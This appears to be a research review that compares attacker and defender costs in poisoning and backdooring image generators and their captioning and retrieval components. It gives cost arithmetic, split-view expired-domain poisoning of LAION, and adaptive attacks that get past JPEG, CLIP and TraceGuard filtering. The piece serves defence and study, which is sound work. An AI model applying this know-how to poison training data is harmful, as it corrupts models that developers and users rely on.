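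Attacks that used more samples did not necessarily need more computing or succeed more often. EvilEdit edits the model's weights directly and needs no training data. Rickrolling the Artist used the most samples, but it trains only the text encoder, which takes minutes. Its images nearly always showed a cat but left out almost everything else in the prompt. The slowest attack in the benchmark, a text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion, took about 29 hours with a fully poisoned dataset.

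All five attackers have access to the model or one of its components. They need little computing, but have difficulty persuading someone to use the result.

### Getting pictures into a web dataset

An attacker without that access has to get pictures into the victim's training data. Carlini and colleagues examined how in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). LAION-400M is a list of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime. An attacker who buys one can put new pictures at the old addresses, so that developers download something the curators never checked. This is a split-view attack. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), which cites Carlini and colleagues, it could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60:

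400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 pictures

$60 / 40,000 = $0.0015 per picture

At 0.15 cents, placing a picture would cost far less than the 3 to 4.5 cents it took to generate one. But the attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list. Most concepts in LAION-Aesthetic appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions. If the captions on the expired domains were similar, 40,000 pictures would include at most about 16 for such a concept (40,000 × 0.0004), too few for Nightshade. The attacker could look for domains with more suitable captions, such as an abandoned site about dogs, but those might cost more.

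The $60 figure applies to one dataset in 2023 and is best not used as a current estimate, because the price and supply of expired domains change. Developers also now use vision-language models to write many of the captions, which weakens attacks that use mislabelled pictures more than those that use disguised ones.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Souly and colleagues calculated that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. No comparable figure exists for image generators, because nobody has established how many poisoned samples it takes to attack one trained from scratch.

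An attacker who publishes new pictures must also allow for losses. A crawler will miss some of them, and the developer's filters will remove others:

samples to publish = samples needed / (share collected × share surviving filters)

If an attack needs 100 samples, crawlers collect 20% of the pictures and half of those survive, the attacker must publish

100 / (0.20 × 0.50) = 1,000 pictures

These shares are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If crawlers collected only 1%, the attacker would have to publish 20,000 pictures. At the earlier price, generating 1,000 pictures costs $32 to $45, and generating 20,000 costs $640 to $900. Optimising them at Nightshade's 94 seconds each takes one graphics card 26 hours for 1,000 pictures and about three weeks for 20,000.

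The formula gives an average, and one attacker's result can be very different. If all 1,000 pictures are on one website and the crawler has a 20% chance of visiting it, the attacker will usually get nothing into the dataset and occasionally get about 500 samples. Spreading the pictures across many unrelated sites would give a result closer to 100, but setting up or gaining access to those sites takes time and money that the price per picture doesn't include.

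## How far do filtering, augmentation and other defences raise the cost?

If a filter removes half of an attacker's pictures, the attacker has to publish twice as many, which may cost only a few dollars more if the pictures are generated. A defence matters more when it removes nearly all of the poison, or when it forces the attacker to obtain something harder to get than pictures, such as a copy of the developer's captioning model. Defences also cost the developer money, usually for every picture in the dataset, because nobody knows in advance which ones are poisoned.

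### Deduplication

Developers remove repeated pictures because repeats waste training time and make a model more likely to memorise them. A typical program converts each picture into an embedding, finds pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and keeps one picture from each group, so a hundred near-copies of a logo are reduced to one.

Varied surrogates can survive near-duplicate filtering because they aren't near-copies. A similarity threshold loose enough to group pictures of different tigers in different forests would also delete a lot of genuine wildlife photography. The attacker therefore has to pay for variety. If an image service can already draw the subject, 400 pictures cost roughly $10 to $15, as Naseh and colleagues estimated. A new logo requires training editing models, as in Silent Branding, so the extra expense is mostly computing.

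Deduplication might catch some attacks whose pictures look varied. SilentBadDiffusion checks that each poisoned picture differs enough from the copyrighted original, but deduplication compares the poisoned pictures with one another, and about 24 of them share each element. BadRDM's four generated surrogates are also at some risk, because the attacker picks them all for their closeness to the same sentence. Nightshade is less exposed because the attacker publishes only the altered dog photographs, which already differ from one another, and not the generated cats, which may look alike.

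These claims about deduplication are inferences from how the attacks work. In the Nightshade group's study of captioning models, Wu and colleagues tested four filters on poisoned training data, but not deduplication. A direct test would be to deduplicate a dataset of generated surrogates at several thresholds and retrain a model each time. Deduplication requires the developer to embed and compare every picture, and it also removes genuine pictures that look alike, such as catalogue photographs.

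### Checking captions with CLIP

The next filter uses CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and caption match poorly. According to Wu and colleagues, developers typically set the cutoff at a similarity of 0.2. For illustration, a cat picture might score 0.30 with a caption about a cat and 0.15 with one about a dog, so the filter would remove the simplest kind of poison, a picture with a mismatched caption.

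Filtering out images that don't match their captions does little against poisoned samples whose captions are true. A picture of a running dog in a red collar fits the caption "a running dog" well enough, and Naseh and colleagues' attacker discards badly matched pairs before publishing anything. About one generated picture in five fails the attacker's check, which adds $2 or $3 to the cost of 400 samples.

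In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that this protection is uneven. They ran a CLIP filter against 19 poisoning set-ups, all aimed at models that match, classify or describe pictures rather than generate them. The filter removed more than 93% of the poison in six set-ups and less than 27% in each of the other 13. It removed none of the poison from two attacks, Shadowcast and MP-Nav. It also discarded about 4.6% of the clean pairs on average. Because the filter runs before training, what it catches depends on the pairs, not on the model later trained on them.

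### Replacing the captions

Many developers no longer rely on web captions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known image generators and found usable documentation for ten. For every documented model since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023, the developers used a vision-language model to write captions. All of them except OpenAI and Google used captioning models that anyone can download.

Recaptioning defeats the simplest dirty-label attack, because the attacker's false captions never reach the generator. Developers adopted it because better captions make better models, so the protection adds almost no cost to what they already do. The captioning itself would cost $60,000 or $150,000 for 100 million pictures, at the prices Wu and colleagues quote for two commercial services ($0.60 and $1.50 per thousand).

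Recaptioning may also weaken some attacks that use accurate captions. Naseh and colleagues' attacker deletes the collar from the caption, but a captioning model may mention it again. The generator would then learn to associate collars with the word "collar", which is harmless. Recaptioning could weaken Silent Branding in the same way if the new captions mention the logo, and it would remove a trigger phrase that exists only in the attacker's captions. Whether the new captions mention a collar or logo depends largely on how detailed they are. By default, Wu and colleagues asked for captions of twenty words or fewer, which could easily leave out a collar.

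Nightshade survives recaptioning, because its pixel changes are meant for the generator's image encoder and don't carry over to captioning models.

### Misleading the captioning model

Recaptioning also gives attackers a new target, the captioning model. In Wu and colleagues' attack, someone who wants dog prompts to produce cats slightly changes the pixels of a cat picture until the captioning model's image encoder represents it much like a photograph of a dog. The model then captions the picture as a dog, though a person would still recognise a cat. The attacker puts the altered cat picture online and uses the dog photograph only as a reference, the reverse of Nightshade.

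With a copy of the captioning model, the attack obtained wrong captions for an average of 72% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 91% from a collection of detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned existing generators on 12,500 pairs, including 125 mislabelled ones for each of 25 concepts. Success was 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, under the loose definition from Nightshade that counts any picture of the wrong concept. The poison rate was high:

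(125 × 25) / 12,500 = 25%

But a model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with a poison rate of 2.5%, reached 97%. Smaller amounts of poison also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 25 samples per concept gave 58% and 50 gave 82%, compared with 9% for a clean model.

The basic attack almost never succeeded when the attacker had no copy of the captioning model. Wu and colleagues optimised a stronger version against eight public image encoders at once, and it misled Microsoft's commercial captioning service on 42% of pictures and Google's on 45%. Their headline figure of over 73% is the success rate of generators trained only on pictures that had already fooled a service, which was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

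An attacker can do the same sorting by submitting pictures to the service and publishing only those that work. To obtain 125 successes, the attacker needs

125 / 0.42 ≈ 298 pictures for Microsoft's service

125 / 0.45 ≈ 278 pictures for Google's service

Wu and colleagues allow five queries per picture, and at that rate the captions would cost about $1 from Microsoft and $2 from Google. If the developer uses a private captioning model, the attacker can't check the pictures first and has to publish the failures too. Success rates varied between captioning models, from 81% on BLIP-3 to 19% on CogVLM. All of these tests, in which the attacker had no copy of the model, used the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to confuse, so the attack would probably succeed less often on other pairs.

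Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

### What the developer can do about false captions

A developer can caption a compressed, blurred or noisy copy of each picture, then train on the original. Wu and colleagues tested this defence against the basic attack and an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows exactly which defences the developer uses and optimises the pictures to withstand JPEG compression and CLIP filtering.

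| Change before captioning | Pictures mislabelled, basic | Pictures mislabelled, adaptive | Generator poisoned, basic | Generator poisoned, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression costs the developer almost nothing and stops the basic attack completely, but an adaptive attacker who knows the defence gets around it with extra computing. Keeping the defence secret might not help much, because the version of the attack built to work on unfamiliar captioning models resisted all three changes without any special preparation, and 70% to 83% of pictures were still mislabelled.

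The developer can also filter the finished pairs. Wu and colleagues set each filter to discard 5% of clean pairs, so a filter that removes 5% of the poison does no better than chance. A filter for picture quality removed 6% of the poison, and one for caption quality removed 1%. Discarding pairs with an unusually high training loss removed 45%, but that would leave about 69 of 125 poison samples, enough for a success rate above 80%. This filter also tends to discard unfamiliar clean pictures, which may be the most useful ones in a new dataset.

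The CLIP filter removed all of the poison from the basic attack but only 6% from the adaptive one. CLIP is public, so the attacker can adjust a picture until CLIP scores it as a match for the false caption. A developer who scored image-caption pairs with a private model would presumably be harder to fool this way.

DiffPure was the most effective defence in the study but required the most computation. It adds noise to each picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with any fine pixel changes. This cut the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%. But it degraded the pictures so much that their captions no longer fitted the originals well, and over a quarter of the training set would have fallen below the usual CLIP threshold. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one NVIDIA Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds per picture.

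Nightshade's authors used the same type of card and needed 94 seconds to make a poisoned picture, which allows a rough comparison of what each side would pay. For a dataset of 100,000 pictures that contains 100 poisoned ones, the costs would be

attacker: 100 × 94 seconds ≈ 2.6 hours

developer: 100,000 × 45 seconds ≈ 52 days

The developer would spend almost 500 times as much computing as the attacker, and the ratio grows with the dataset.

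Using several captioning models is cheaper. With three models and a caption chosen at random, weighted by how well it fitted the picture, the adaptive attack mislabelled 38% of pictures and poisoned the generator 60% of the time. When the developer always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, mislabelling rose to 99%. The attacker had already optimised the pictures for CLIP, so the false caption almost always scored highest. Both methods require three captions per picture.

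### Detecting and removing pixel changes

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, try to find the changes themselves and subtract them. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain the procedure. A neural network takes in a picture x, suppresses what the picture shows and reconstructs only the suspected change, δ̂. The program then computes the entropy of δ̂, which here measures how much detail the reconstruction contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture and computes

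x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed works because the changes made by one tool follow regular patterns. According to its project page, the researchers learned those patterns from publicly available poisoned examples.

Foerster and colleagues report detecting Nightshade pictures with a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%. If one poisoned picture in 5,000 escapes detection, an attacker who needs 100 to get through has to publish about 500,000. Making them at 94 seconds each would take one graphics card about a year and a half.

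A true negative rate of 100% in the test doesn't rule out false positives in a web-scale dataset. If the test had included 10,000 clean pictures, for example, a standard statistical rule would still allow a real false positive rate as high as 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%, which is about 1.8 million pictures in LAION-5B. That would be tolerable if the developer only subtracted a faint pattern from those pictures instead of deleting them.

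The more serious limit is that LightShed learns from examples of known tools. Foerster and colleagues found that a single model can recognise several kinds of change, but it would have no labelled examples of an attacker's private method. The attacker's extra work is then developing that method. Combining existing tools instead seems to be a bad idea. Martin and colleagues applied Nightshade and then Glaze to the same pictures and found that this made the changes easier to detect, although their main test used only nine original pictures.

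Researchers developed most of these removal methods against tools that artists use to protect their work, so the "defender" is sometimes a company that wants to train on pictures without permission. Foerster, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says artists need to know they are still at risk. The makers of Glaze dispute some claims of successful removal. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier method and found that it had little effect for artists who weren't already famous and that it harmed clean pictures. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an image model removed Glaze's changes, and that the Glaze team then released an update and pointed out that this method also degrades the pictures.

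Removing protective changes from images may be getting easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models can now defeat these changes, in which case a developer wouldn't need a specialised tool. The developer would still have to run an image model on every picture, and doing so wouldn't help against pictures with no hidden changes, such as a plainly visible cat or a generated dog in a red collar.

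### Searching for patterns across the dataset

A filter that examines pairs one at a time can miss something they have in common. TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own method, compares each pair with its neighbours. One of its measures takes the ten pictures most similar to picture i and checks whether their captions resemble caption i:

support(i) = (1/10) · Σ_j sim(caption i, caption j)

TraceGuard ranks image-caption pairs in several ways by how suspicious they look, removes those near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to decide how many to remove. One measure compares each pair with its neighbours. A cat picture with a dog caption scores low because its neighbours are other cats. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset and test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better.

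Across the same 19 set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. The strongest alternative removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean pairs. A high removal rate didn't always stop the attack, though. Against one attack, ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. Removing every poisoned sample lowered that rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed was enough for the attack to work.

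The results may not carry over to image generators. TraceGuard uses CLIP to find neighbours, and Nightshade's changes aren't aimed at CLIP, so an altered dog photograph may still have ordinary dog photographs as neighbours and get an ordinary score. TraceGuard missed the poison from another attack, BadCLIP++, at every rate below 5% that Li and colleagues tried, and a hundred Nightshade pictures in a dataset of 100,000 are only 0.1%.

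An attacker who knows the method can vary the wording of the captions with little effort. With one attack, two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison removed to 13%, and success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. With BadCLIP++, changing both pictures and wording hid 99% of the poison but also reduced the attack's success from 87% to 8% before any filtering. Filtering also discards clean data, even when nobody has attacked. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in unpoisoned datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a mixed one.

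### Cropping, compression and noise during training

The trainer applies augmentation last, as pictures enter training. Surrogates that plainly show their subject should mostly survive it, because a cat is still recognizable after the picture is flipped or compressed. Cropping might remove a small logo or a collar from some pictures, but the attacker could make up for that with more samples. Flipping could cause more trouble for an attacker promoting a brand, since the model might learn to draw the logo backwards.

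Fine pixel changes are more fragile, but the noise that diffusion training already adds doesn't protect Stable Diffusion from them. That noise is added to the image encoder's output, and by then a dog picture altered by Nightshade already has the features of a cat. To disrupt the change, a developer has to alter the pixels before the encoder processes them.

The evidence on how well this works is indirect. Wu and colleagues' tests of compression, blur and noise affected only the captions, because the generator trained on the original pictures. Martin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Glaze's changes kept some of their effect after compression and moderate resizing. An attacker can prepare for augmentation by including it in the optimisation, as the adaptive attack on captioning models did for JPEG compression. This takes more computing and may make the change harder to hide.

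Results from image classifiers are a poor guide to how well augmentation can defend image generators. A classifier can train on blurred pictures and still identify what they show, but a generator learns to produce pictures like those it trains on. Heavy blurring or compression of the training images will therefore make its output blurred or blocky. This limits how strong the augmentation can be, however well it removes the poison.

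### Defending a retrieval system

BadRDM bypasses all of these checks on training data, because the attacker supplies the retriever and the database. Fang and colleagues tested five defences on the text task:

| Defence | Attack success | FID on clean prompts | CLIP match to clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 21.59 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuning the retriever on clean pairs | 81.0% | 18.72 | 0.297 |
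| CleanCLIP, another fine-tuning method | 90.3% | 19.16 | 0.297 |
| Unlearning the backdoor | 90.2% | 22.55 | 0.289 |
| UFID, which detects suspicious queries | 40.5% | 21.59 | 0.304 |
| Altering the words of each prompt | 96.3% | 26.28 | 0.277 |

After fine-tuning on clean pairs, the attack still worked four times out of five. Naseh and colleagues' backdoor also remained detectable after training on 50,000 clean pairs. The effect of fine-tuning on image quality is unclear, because FID improved but a version of FID based on CLIP features worsened from 3.72 to 5.67. Fine-tuning also requires the developer to have clean pairs and do a training run, without requiring extra samples from the attacker. Altering prompts was the worst choice because it reduced quality and hardly affected the attack.

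UFID did best. It generates pictures from slightly changed versions of each incoming prompt and uses them to judge whether the prompt is suspicious. This adds computation to every request. With four changed versions per prompt, for example, the operator would generate five pictures to deliver one. The quality scores are identical to those of the undefended system, as they would be if UFID left accepted prompts unchanged. They therefore don't show how many harmless prompts it would block.

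A user can avoid BadRDM by searching the attacker's database with the original CLIP text encoder, but loses any real improvement the custom retriever offered. The attacker would then need to find a phrase that works with an unmodified retriever, as JOB does. This takes a separate search for each target and succeeds much less often.
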